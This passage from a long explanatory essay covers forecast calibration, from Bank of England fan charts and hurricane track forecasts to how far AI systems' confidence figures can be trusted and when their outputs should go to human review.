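where $y_{t+h}$ is the outcome $h$ periods ahead, $x_t$ the list of current conditions and $\tau$ the chosen point, here 0.9.

To estimate the 90th percentile, statisticians assign a penalty of 0.9 for each unit by which an outcome exceeds the estimate and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. They then choose the coefficients that give the lowest total penalty. Raising the estimate slightly reduces the penalty for each outcome above it by nine times as much as it increases the penalty for each outcome below it, so the total is lowest when nine outcomes lie below the estimate for each one above. The coefficients can differ between percentiles, so higher oil prices, for example, can raise the 90th percentile of inflation a lot and the 10th hardly at all. Statisticians therefore estimate the skew from past data, whereas the Bank's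 committee had to decide on it.

Aikman and colleagues predicted inflation from recent inflation, expected inflation, the balance between job vacancies and unemployment, conditions in the corporate bond market and oil prices. They predicted economic growth from recent activity, financial stress, global credit and the price of imported fuel. They produced forecasts for 2004 to early 2025, estimating the coefficients for each date from earlier data.

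They tested calibration by finding where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on. Both methods' inflation forecasts passed. For growth, the fans were calibrated in the near term but failed two of three versions of a test covering all horizons, and the regressions failed all three.

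The researchers then compared how much probability each method had given to what actually happened, separately for the centre and the tails of the distribution. For inflation, the fans did better in 18 of 20 comparisons, which covered horizons from the current quarter to three years ahead. The regressions did better only in the tails at three years. For growth, the regressions gave better probabilities for extreme outcomes at horizons of a year or more, and the fans did better for the current and following quarters.

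The fan charts were hard to beat for inflation, although Bernanke criticised their conceptual foundations. The regressions probably even had some benefit of hindsight, because the researchers searched for the combination of predictors that forecast best. The results are provisional, because the researchers were still refining their models in December 2025.

Even if the fans scored clearly better than the regressions, that would not show that the committee's changes to the width and skew helped. The fans and the regressions also had different central forecasts, and a fan centred closer to the outcome can score well with the wrong width. To test the adjustments, a researcher would need to compare each fan before and after the committee changed it, or assess the centre, width and skew separately.

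### Separating the centre from the width and the skew

In *Does judgment improve macroeconomic density forecasts?* (2021), Galvão, Garratt and Mitchell applied the second approach to UK inflation and growth. They defined judgement as the difference between professional forecasters' probability distributions and those of statistical models. They added the experts' mean, variance and skew to the models' forecasts to see which improved them.

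Entropic tilting changes a model's distribution as little as possible while making it match some feature of the experts' forecast. *Entropic Tilting of Forecasts to SPF Histograms* (Clark and Mertens, 2025) gives a simple example. Inflation exceeds 2% in 60% of a model's simulated futures, but experts put the chance at 50%. The statistician multiplies the weight of every simulation above 2% by 5/6 and the weight of every other simulation by 5/4. Each group then has half the probability (0.6 × 5/6 = 0.4 × 5/4 = 0.5), and the shape of the distribution within each group stays the same. Statisticians can also use entropic tilting to match only the experts' mean, or the mean and variance together.

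Galvão and colleagues found that using the experts' means tended to improve the forecasts at short horizons and when economic uncertainty was high. Using the experts' variances made short-term forecasts worse, although it could improve forecasts of extreme outcomes further ahead. Using their skews generally made forecasts worse. The exception was longer-term growth after the Great Recession, when the models were slower than the experts to reflect the reduced risk of a slump. The general finding on skew casts some doubt on the Bank of England's old procedure, in which the committee expressed its view of the risks through the skew of its fan charts.

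Euro-area forecasts show a similar pattern. *Combining Bayesian VAR and survey density forecasts* (Bańbura, Brenna and colleagues) found that professional forecasters' central forecasts for 2001 to 2019 were good but their probability distributions were poor. Adding the experts' mean to the models improved accuracy, but adding their variance as well generally made the forecasts worse. In the United States, *Are macroeconomic density forecasts informative?* (Clements, 2018) compared experts' distributions with ones that, like the hurricane cone, based their width on average past uncertainty. The experts' combined forecasts were no better, even at the shortest horizons, where their knowledge of current conditions should help most.

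Experts' adjustments may help more during crises. Clark and Mertens studied US forecasts from 1996 to 2025 and found that adding experts' probabilities improved a good statistical model on average, but the gains came only from the years around the Great Recession and the start of the Covid pandemic. Bańbura and colleagues found that the experts' variance became useful during the pandemic, when the models' estimates of uncertainty rose sharply. The experts probably understood that the collapse in output had an unusual cause, which the models could not learn from earlier data.

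These results do not establish that experts judge uncertainty well in a crisis. Clark and Mertens matched the experts' whole distribution, so some of the improvement may have come from its centre rather than its spread. Most of the useful information was in the unemployment forecasts, which the survey has included in this form only since 2009. Two crises are also a small sample for a general rule, especially since forecasters must decide whether a period is abnormal before they know how it will end.

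### Hurricane tracks in 2025 and 2026

Cangialosi and colleagues compared the official track forecasts of 2025 with model forecasts at the same times. The table gives the average error, in nautical miles, of the official forecast, the ensemble mean of Google DeepMind's AI model and, in the Atlantic, HCCA. HCCA, a consensus aid, combines several models, weighting each by its past performance and correcting for known biases.

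| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Atlantic, HCCA | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

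DeepMind's model beat the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours in the Atlantic and from 48 to 120 hours in the eastern Pacific. Cangialosi and colleagues call the Atlantic difference slight because they measure skill, the percentage improvement over a simple baseline that ignores the current state of the atmosphere. At 48 hours, the official forecast had a skill of 74% and DeepMind's model 78%, but the model's average error in distance was 16% smaller.

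The official forecasters already use the models in the comparison, so this was not a contest between people and a machine. They could have copied DeepMind's track and, over these hours, done better on average. But they had little reason to do so in 2025, because it was the center's first season with AI models in operational use. Some models' forecasts did not reliably arrive on time, and DeepMind's was unavailable for the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific. Nobody knew in advance which of a dozen Atlantic track aids would do best, so the right choice looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time.

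The 2026 season has weakened that defence. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports preliminary figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. In these figures, DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, by as much as 30% at five days. The figures are unofficial and the season is unfinished, but forecasters had a year's record of the model by then. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the center had also added it to some of its consensus aids.

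The same article describes a DeepMind paper, published in *Nature* in August 2026, in which the model's three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. That supports giving the model more weight, but the comparison is between models and does not test whether a forecaster can improve on the new one.

To estimate what forecasters add, we need to compare the official forecast with the best automatic combination of the models available to them. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official errors were 6% to 7% smaller than HCCA's at 48 and 72 hours, and slightly larger at 120 hours. This may overstate the forecasters' contribution, because they could use DeepMind's very good model, which HCCA probably lacked since the model joined the consensus aids only in 2026. From 2023 to 2025, official Atlantic tracks were about as accurate as the best consensus aids, so the forecasters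 did not clearly improve on a good weighted average of models.

The five-day comparisons in particular cover few storms. They include 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, but many of these were made six hours apart for the same storm, so one badly predicted storm could account for much of the difference.

Forecasters also want the official forecast to be steady. When a model's track shifts, they usually move the official forecast gradually until they are satisfied that the change is real, because an evacuation order is hard to reverse. Local 10 reports that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest errors overall but jumped back and forth, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right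 track sooner. A table of average errors does not show how steady a forecast was or how soon it settled on the right track. However, a computer could also steady the forecast by averaging a model's successive runs, so steadiness alone does not require a person.

### Rapid intensification

Forecasters have had a clearer advantage in predicting rapid intensification, an increase in a storm's maximum winds of at least 30 knots (56 km/h) in 24 hours. It is rare and dangerous. Even in the Atlantic season of 2025, when it was unusually frequent, it accounted for only about 10% of forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues measured success with the critical success index:

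$$CSI=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}+\text{false alarms}}.$$

If rapid intensification occurs ten times, a forecaster who predicts four of those cases and raises two false alarms scores 4/12, or 0.33. A forecaster who never predicts it would be right about 90% of the time but score zero.

From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts detected more cases of rapid intensification than the available models and had a higher index in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. The comparison covers only storms that intensified rapidly at some point, so it leaves out false alarms for storms that never did. Forecasters raise false alarms too. In 2025, they had large errors for Jerry, which did not strengthen as predicted. They also underestimate rapid intensification in the eastern Pacific, where some models had smaller errors beyond 36 hours, although the sample was small.

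Newer information may help explain the forecasters' advantage. The main American global model's noon run, for example, is not ready until about 16:00, an hour after the center has to publish, so forecasters use the previous run, adjusted to match the storm's latest position and strength. They can combine it with recent satellite images and measurements from aircraft flying into the storm, which may show that its core is becoming better organised. The center's operations chief, Dan Brown, told AFP that examining such data is the specialist's job. But aircraft data also improve the models, so the forecaster does not deserve credit for all of the benefit.

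Overall, forecasters had no such advantage on wind strength. Across all Atlantic forecasts in 2025, the official forecasts were off by an average of 13.1 knots at 48 hours, compared with 12.3 for DeepMind's model, and at 96 hours the two were almost equal. Forecasters can also lose an advantage when developers correct a weakness that forecasters already knew about. The European weather centre's AI model greatly underestimated storm strength, which gave forecasters good reason to discount it. According to Local 10, the model's developers introduced a correction in August 2026 that had cut the error by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms.

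### Which adjustments have helped?

In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), the American meteorologist Leonard Snellman warned that forecasters were coming to rely passively on computer guidance, which he called "meteorological cancer". He feared that people who merely passed on the computer's output would stop practising meteorology. Comparisons of accuracy can't show whether he was right, because a forecaster who copies excellent guidance may have the best average score in the office and still be unprepared when it fails.

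*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) examines how much US forecasters improved on model guidance. Over two decades, their next-day predictions of rainfall of an inch or more were 20% to 40% better than those of two American models, and 5% to 15% better than those of the leading European model. They also improved on statistically corrected temperature guidance, with generally large gains when they changed it by at least 8°F (4.4°C). Like the hurricane forecasters, they beat individual models but not the best combination, an ensemble statistically corrected for bias and adapted to local detail.

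Commercial forecasting, where companies often use software to predict sales and planners then adjust the results, shows a similar difference between large and small changes. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies and found that adjustments improved average accuracy in three of them. The larger adjustments tended to help most, while the smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, which were more often in the wrong direction, apparently because planners were too optimistic.

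A planner may make a large change because she knows about a promotion or a lost customer that the software has no record of, and a small one because the forecast looks a little low, which the software could have worked out from the same sales figures. If so, the gain comes from the information behind the change, and telling planners to make bigger changes would not help.

Experts can also be right about the direction and go too far. According to *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (2024), McNees found in 1990 that judgement generally improved economic forecasts but that forecasters tended to over-adjust. An organisation that has kept both versions of its forecasts can measure this by estimating $b$ in

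$$\text{outcome}-\text{model}=b\,(\text{adjusted}-\text{model})+\text{error}.$$

If $b$ is 1, the adjustments have been about the right size. If it is 0.5, the organisation should halve them. If it is 0, they have contained no useful information.

From 2015 to 2025, expert adjustments improved the Bank of England's forecasts of current growth but not its forecasts of inflation a year or more ahead. For growth in the year to the current quarter, three statistical and economic models would have had errors about three times as large as the Bank's. The Bank credits staff judgement during the pandemic, when models based on past data could not account for the government closing shops. For inflation a year ahead, however, a mechanical run of the Bank's main economic model was as accurate as the published forecast, and at two and three years its errors were about 10% smaller. The Bank considers that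 difference minor, and the test used an improved version of the model that forecasters did not have for most of the period.

For unemployment in the current quarter, however, a simple model that extrapolated from past unemployment had an error only about 30% as large as the Bank's. This was partly because the Bank assumed that the government's scheme to pay the wages of workers sent home during the pandemic would end on the announced date, but the government repeatedly extended it. The simple model used no information about the scheme, so this wrong assumption did not affect its forecasts.

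## How far can an AI system's own confidence be trusted?

Experts who improved on a calculated forecast often knew something that the calculation had left out. To tell whether an AI system's confidence figure has also left something out, a reviewer needs to know how the system produced it. One program may calculate 90% from the pixels of an image, while a language model asked how sure it is may generate "90" as it would any other word.

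### Where the figure comes from

A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, first computes a score for each category. It then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where $z_k$ is the score of category $k$. The results are positive and add up to one, whether or not they match observed frequencies. During training, software adjusts the classifier to give the correct category of each example a higher probability. Even when the classifier gets nearly every training example right, it can still reduce its training error by raising 95% to 99%. The higher figures carry over to new cases, on which it is less accurate. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that large image classifiers had become overconfident in this way.

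A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is 0.36. Longer answers usually get lower figures simply because they are longer, so Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, use an average that corrects for length:

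$$s=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right).$$

This gives 0.71 for the same answer. But both figures measure the probability of a particular wording. A model might split its probability between "no pneumonia" and "the lungs are clear", giving each a low probability even though nearly all of its probability supports the same diagnosis.

Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, tried to solve this problem for medical images by training a model to score a fixed list of possible answers directly. In three of four kinds of task, a measure of miscalibration was lower by a factor of 9 to 126 than for a similar model that wrote its answers as text, with about the same accuracy. The new model was also trained on more detailed data for each image, so scoring a fixed list may not explain all of the improvement.

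Users of commercial language models often have no access to token probabilities, but they can ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model generates this number as text, so it need not match the token probabilities or the model's past accuracy.

A user can also ask a model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning. If eight agree, the confidence is 80%. This figure is low when the model guesses differently each time, but stays high when it repeats the same mistake. Different models can also make the same mistake. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to predict whether they would solve each of 100 programming tasks. All three predicted the same result on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

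Stated confidence has done surprisingly well against the alternatives. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on web-research tasks and expert-level exam questions. In all 15 combinations of model and test, the confidence the model stated at the end separated right answers from wrong ones better than any measure based on token probabilities. For two of the models, the researchers also measured agreement among eight attempts, which worked better than stated confidence on the exam questions but worse on web research.

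### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers, called a prediction set, that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a hospital wants its sets to contain the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time. It has 99 X-rays with confirmed diagnoses that were not used to train its AI system. For each X-ray, it calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the system assigned to the correct diagnosis. It then takes the 90th smallest score, say 0.85.

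For a new X-ray, the set includes every diagnosis with an error score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%. If the program gives 70% to "normal", 20% to "pneumonia" and 10% to "heart failure", the set contains the first two. In general, with $n$ earlier cases and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, and the guarantee is

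$$P\bigl(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $X_{n+1}$ is the new case, $Y_{n+1}$ its true answer and $C$ the prediction set.

The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new X-ray's error score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The program's probabilities do not have to be calibrated, but if they are poor, the sets become larger, and a doctor who often receives a list of every possible diagnosis learns little from it.

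The 90% is also an average. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of adults but only 70% of children, and a fifth of the patients are children, the overall rate is still 90%. If the hospital replaces its X-ray machine, the new images are not exchangeable with the old ones, and the guarantee no longer holds. Similar methods can set thresholds for human review, and they depend on past cases in the same way.

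### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for overconfident classifiers, divides every score by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(T)=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Suppose a program assigns scores of 4, 2 and 1 to an X-ray.

| Diagnosis | Score | Probability at $T=1$ | Probability at $T=2$ |
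|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| Pneumonia | 2 | 11.4% | 23.1% |
| Heart failure | 1 | 4.2% | 14.0% |

"Normal" loses more than 20 points but remains first, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number cannot change their order. The program's answers and accuracy therefore stay the same.

Developers choose the temperature $T$ using labelled cases kept out of training, by finding the value that gives the correct answers the highest probability overall. With only two categories, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so odds of 9 to 1 (90%) become 3 to 1 (75%). This is the right correction for the 100 outputs with 90% confidence, since only 75 of them were right.

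With three or more categories, temperature scaling can change which of two cases has the higher confidence. Suppose one image has probabilities of 62%, 19% and 19%, and another has 60%, 40% and almost 0%. At $T=2$, their highest probabilities become about 47% and 55%, so the second image now ranks higher. This change may help or harm a reviewer's choice of cases, because developers choose $T$ to correct the overall level of confidence rather than to rank cases.

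A stated confidence has no scores to divide, but developers can use Platt scaling, which fits two numbers $w$ and $b$ to past results:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p')=w\,\operatorname{logit}(p)+b, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, and reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.01. The area under the ROC curve was only 0.58 before the correction, and Platt scaling with a positive $w$ cannot change it. The corrected confidence scores therefore reflect how often the model fails but give little help in finding the failures.

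### Measured calibration, from short questions to open problems

Early studies of language models were fairly encouraging. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models' probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities. Most of the questions in these studies had short answers, but people now ask models to search many documents, write software or prove theorems.

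On some short tasks, some AI systems' confidence now closely matches their accuracy. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models whether each of 198 portraits was real or AI-generated, and how confident they were. Among the 14 models tested in June 2026, average confidence exceeded accuracy by as much as 29 percentage points. For five newer models tested in July, the gap was at most 6 points, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol it was at most 0.1.

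The same model was much less reliable on financial documents. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, wrote 41 questions about an invented set of company files and ran each question three times. With only the relevant files available, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, but 17% of them were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated. Sánchez works for an AI company. His automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers because of their format, so the true overconfidence is probably smaller.

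The gap was far larger in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open problems in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. After removing problems that were unclear or already solved, they had 87 left. The model's stated probabilities implied that it would solve about 54, but it solved 9.

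The coding models in the table report their confidence after inspecting a finished patch, and the mathematics model reports its confidence before attempting a proof. The other confidence figures are reported with the final answer.

| Task | System | Average confidence | Share right | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits (Kim and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 93% | not given |
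| Financial documents (Sánchez) | Claude Fable 5 | 92% | 89% | not given |
| Financial documents (Sánchez) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 83% | not given |
| Web research and exam questions (Li and colleagues) | Five open-weight models | 65% | 31% | 0.85 |
| Programming (Kaddour and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Programming (Kaddour and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |
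| Programming (Kaddour and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Open mathematical problems (Khaitan and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% | 0.71 |

Confidence generally falls as tasks become harder, but accuracy falls much faster. A calibration result therefore applies only to a particular model on a particular kind of task. For example, the finding that GPT-5.6 Sol is calibrated to within 0.1 points applies only to portraits.

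The choice of questions can also exaggerate overconfidence. If a model's estimates of its chances of solving problems are partly guesswork, the problems with the highest estimates will include many for which the estimate is too high. This selection effect probably explains part of the 51-point gap in the mathematics result, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

A similar effect may explain two very different results for the same models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse.

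Scale AI calculates calibration error from models' stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Scale AI's February 2026 figures show an error of 46% for Opus 4.6 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The organisers kept only questions that leading AI models had failed, which removed many of the questions on which high confidence would have been justified. Some of the official answers may also be wrong.

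### Changed conditions and hidden groups

Distribution shift makes a confidence figure less reliable when accuracy falls more than confidence does. Sánchez repeated his questions with the relevant files mixed in with many irrelevant ones. For the Claude Fable 5 answers that included a confidence figure, accuracy fell by about 9 points, from 89% to 81%, while average confidence fell by only 4. In more than half of these runs, the model had also used up its search allowance and had to answer with what it had found. A bank that had tested the model on only the relevant files would have found it nearly calibrated, but the model would have been overconfident when searching the bank's full archive.

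Much smaller changes can matter. Kim and colleagues showed each model four labelled portraits before the test, and when they changed these portraits, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 93% to as low as 84.5%. The test images also changed slightly, which may account for part of the drop, but a calibration record depends on the prompt as well as the model.

An average can also hide opposite errors in different groups. In Sánchez's test with only the relevant files, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered all the questions that required two linked look-ups but only 67% of those that required five. It stated at least 90% confidence every time. If a developer replaced every confidence figure with 83%, the overall share of right answers, the ECE would fall to about zero. But the new figure would be 17 points too low for the easiest questions and 16 points too high for the hardest. These groups are small,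 with eight and seven questions respectively, but the reviewer would probably care most about the hardest questions.

The portrait results may hide a similar problem. GPT-5.6 Sol detected 94% of the portraits made with Google's Imagen 3 but only 80% of those made with ChatGPT. To be calibrated on both, its confidence had to be about 14 points lower on the ChatGPT portraits. A gap that large seems unlikely, because its confidence was only 8.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones across the whole test.

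### Training that rewards confident answers

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Suppose a grader awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so training favours guessing over admitting ignorance. The grader ignores any confidence the model states, so training does nothing to make that confidence accurate. If human raters also prefer answers that sound sure, training will raise the model's stated confidence.

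OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) measured the effect of this further training on a set of multiple-choice questions. The ECE of the model's answer probabilities rose from 0.007 before the training to 0.074 after it. Tang and Chen describe the same pattern in later research, where the training that makes models more accurate also inflates their confidence.

Developers can change the reward. In 2025, Damani and colleagues trained language models with a reward that subtracts a Brier penalty:

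$$R=y-(q-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest when $q=p$, and its value is then $p^2$. The model earns more by being right more often and cannot gain by overstating its confidence. Such training still covers only the tasks that developers include in it, so distribution shift remains a problem.

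More computation may also help. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at its standard one, but the high setting was no better, at 0.121. Newer models do not always score better. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score of the 15 models, 0.367, behind older Google models.

### One figure for many steps

An AI agent works on a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web or editing a file. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right and any error ruins the result, the chance of success is only 67% ($0.98^{20}$), assuming the errors are independent. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) argue in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* that calibration methods for single answers do not work for agents because errors compound in this way and outside tools can give unreliable information.

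A reviewer needs to know what each confidence figure refers to. An agent may be 98% sure that it has opened the right file and have little chance of finishing the job. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target as

$$c_t\approx P(Y=1\mid h_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the confidence at step $t$, $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far, and $Y$ is 1 if the whole task succeeds. Asking whether the current step is correct would often have no clear answer, because several different actions may lead to a solution.

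The confidence that agents report partway through a task has been a poor predictor of success. Halfway through the tasks that Li and colleagues studied, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs eventually succeeded, and the average area under the ROC curve was at most 0.60. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65% and the area had risen to 0.85. The agents often switched from one line of search to another, so a confidence figure from the middle of a run often referred to an approach that the agent later dropped. In one web-research test, 87% of runs included at least one such switch.

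An AI system's doubt can be as uninformative as its confidence. Kaddour and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate the chance of success at three points during each programming task. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. The actual success rate was 27%, so the model went from overconfident to underconfident. Its estimates fell slightly more on tasks that eventually succeeded than on those that failed.

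Developers can also combine the confidence figures from all the steps. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares the last figure, the average and the lowest. For a standard agent, the ECE was 0.306 with the last figure and 0.255 with the lowest. Taking the lowest figure reduces an overconfident agent's estimates, which improves calibration even if it doesn't help to identify failures. Li and colleagues tested six ways of combining the figures, and none separated success from failure better than the last figure alone.

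### Where the figure sorts right from wrong

An area under the ROC curve of 0.85 is useful even when confidence is 34 points too high on average. Li and colleagues treated every run with a final confidence below 80% as a predicted failure. About 95% of those runs had failed, compared with 62% of all runs, but the rule identified only 46% of the failures. With a cut-off of 90%, it identified 76% of the failures, and 88% of the runs it flagged had failed. Restarting the task when the final confidence was low also produced more correct answers than interrupting the agent when its confidence dipped during the run, for a similar number of steps.

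Those averages imply that roughly a third of the runs with a confidence of 90% or more also failed. Low confidence was therefore a good reason to distrust a result, but high confidence was a much weaker reason to accept one.

Even the mathematics model's confidence figures had some value. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems (24%) to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and 5 of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with time to pursue only a few problems would have done better by starting with those the model rated highest. But with only nine successes, some on closely related problems, chance could easily have moved the area under the ROC curve by 0.1 in either direction.

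Confidence can be more informative for code than the weak programming results suggest. Li and colleagues also tested three models on command-line tasks, where the final confidence figure had an area of 0.79 to 0.87, compared with 0.51 to 0.58 for the patches that Kaddour and colleagues studied. The command-line agents could run commands and see the results before stating their confidence. The models assessing patches could read the code but not run it, and they tended to approve changes that looked plausible. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison does not prove that access to results caused the gap.

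Asking the assessing model to look for bugs before giving a figure helped in some cases. In a standard review, the model gave a patch that failed an 85% chance of being correct. When asked to look for bugs, it found that a later part of the program would discard the new information, and gave the patch a 25% chance. Across all 100 tasks, this instruction raised Claude Opus 4.5's area under the ROC curve from 0.55 to 0.64, although a gain of that size could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it lowered confidence about equally on good and bad patches, which Platt scaling could have done without a second review.

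## What rule decides which outputs a person should see?

Suppose a hospital has established that its X-ray program is right 90% of the time when it reports "no pneumonia." Whether a doctor should check those X-rays depends on that figure, but also on how much harm a wrong result does, what the doctor's time costs, and how often she would misread the same X-rays.

### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the true chance that an output is right, $L$ the loss from an error, $c$ the cost of a review, and $h$ the reviewer's error rate on such cases. If the hospital accepts the output unchecked, it loses $(1-p)L$ on average. If the doctor reviews it, the hospital pays $c$ and loses another $hL$ on average through her errors. Review therefore pays when

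$$c+hL<(1-p)L, \quad\text{or}\quad p<1-h-\frac{c}{L}.$$

If a wrong output costs 1,000, a review costs 20 and the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, the confidence threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 0.02, or 93%. At 93% confidence, accepting and reviewing both cost 70 on average.

The rule depends on the true probability, but an overconfident system reports a higher one. Suppose the program reports 95% for outputs that are right only 85% of the time. The hospital skips the review because 95% is above the threshold, and loses 150 on average instead of 70. The opposite mistake costs less here. If the program reports 85% for outputs that are right 95% of the time, the hospital spends 70 on a review when accepting the output would have cost 50 on average. Unnecessary reviews are also easier to notice because they appear in the staff budget, whereas nobody may trace the errors missed by skipping reviews.

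The threshold changes with the other three quantities:

| Loss from an error | Cost of a review | Reviewer's error rate | Review below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 5% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 5% | 94.8% |
| 200 | 20 | 5% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 5% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20% | 78% |

Making errors ten times as serious raises the threshold by less than two percentage points. The threshold can never exceed 95%, however serious the errors are, because a reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time cannot improve on outputs that are right more than 95% of the time. For those outputs the hospital needs a better check, such as a further test or a second doctor. The 5% is the error rate of the reviewer's final decision, so it may be lower if she sees the program's answer and uses it well.

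The rule also assumes that the reviewer's errors do as much harm as the system's. Suppose the program reports "pneumonia" and is right 80% of the time. If it is wrong, a healthy patient takes unnecessary antibiotics, a loss of 100, so the expected loss from accepting the output is 20. For every hundred of these cases a doctor reviews, she might wrongly clear one patient who has pneumonia, a loss of 1,000. Her review costs 20 and adds at least 10 in expected losses, so the hospital should accept "pneumonia" at 80% even though it reviews "no pneumonia" at 92%. A hospital that sets one confidence threshold for every diagnosis will get at least one of these decisions wrong.

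### From rejecting cases to learning to defer

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites C. K. Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition as early work on classifiers that can reject a case instead of labelling it. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) credits Chow's 1970 paper with formalising the trade-off between errors and rejections when each rejection has a stated cost. If a rejection always costs $c$, the system should reject when $p<1-c/L$, which is the cost rule with $h=0$. In the worked example, the threshold would be 98%.

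This reject option does not account for who handles the case next. Madras and colleagues addressed this in 2018 with learning to defer, in which developers train a system both to answer and to decide when a person should answer instead. If review took no time or money, the best rule would be to defer whenever the person is more likely than the system to be right.

Low confidence alone is therefore a poor reason to send an output to a person. Suppose the program has a 55% chance of being right about a blurred X-ray, and the doctor has a 50% chance. On a clear but unusual X-ray, the program has an 85% chance and the doctor 98%. If each error costs the hospital 1,000 and each review costs 20, sending her the blurred image makes the hospital 70 worse off on average, while sending her the unusual one makes it 110 better off. A rule that sends the least confident output first would choose the blurred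 image.

In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag found a way to train such a system. They added "defer" to the list of possible answers and used the training loss

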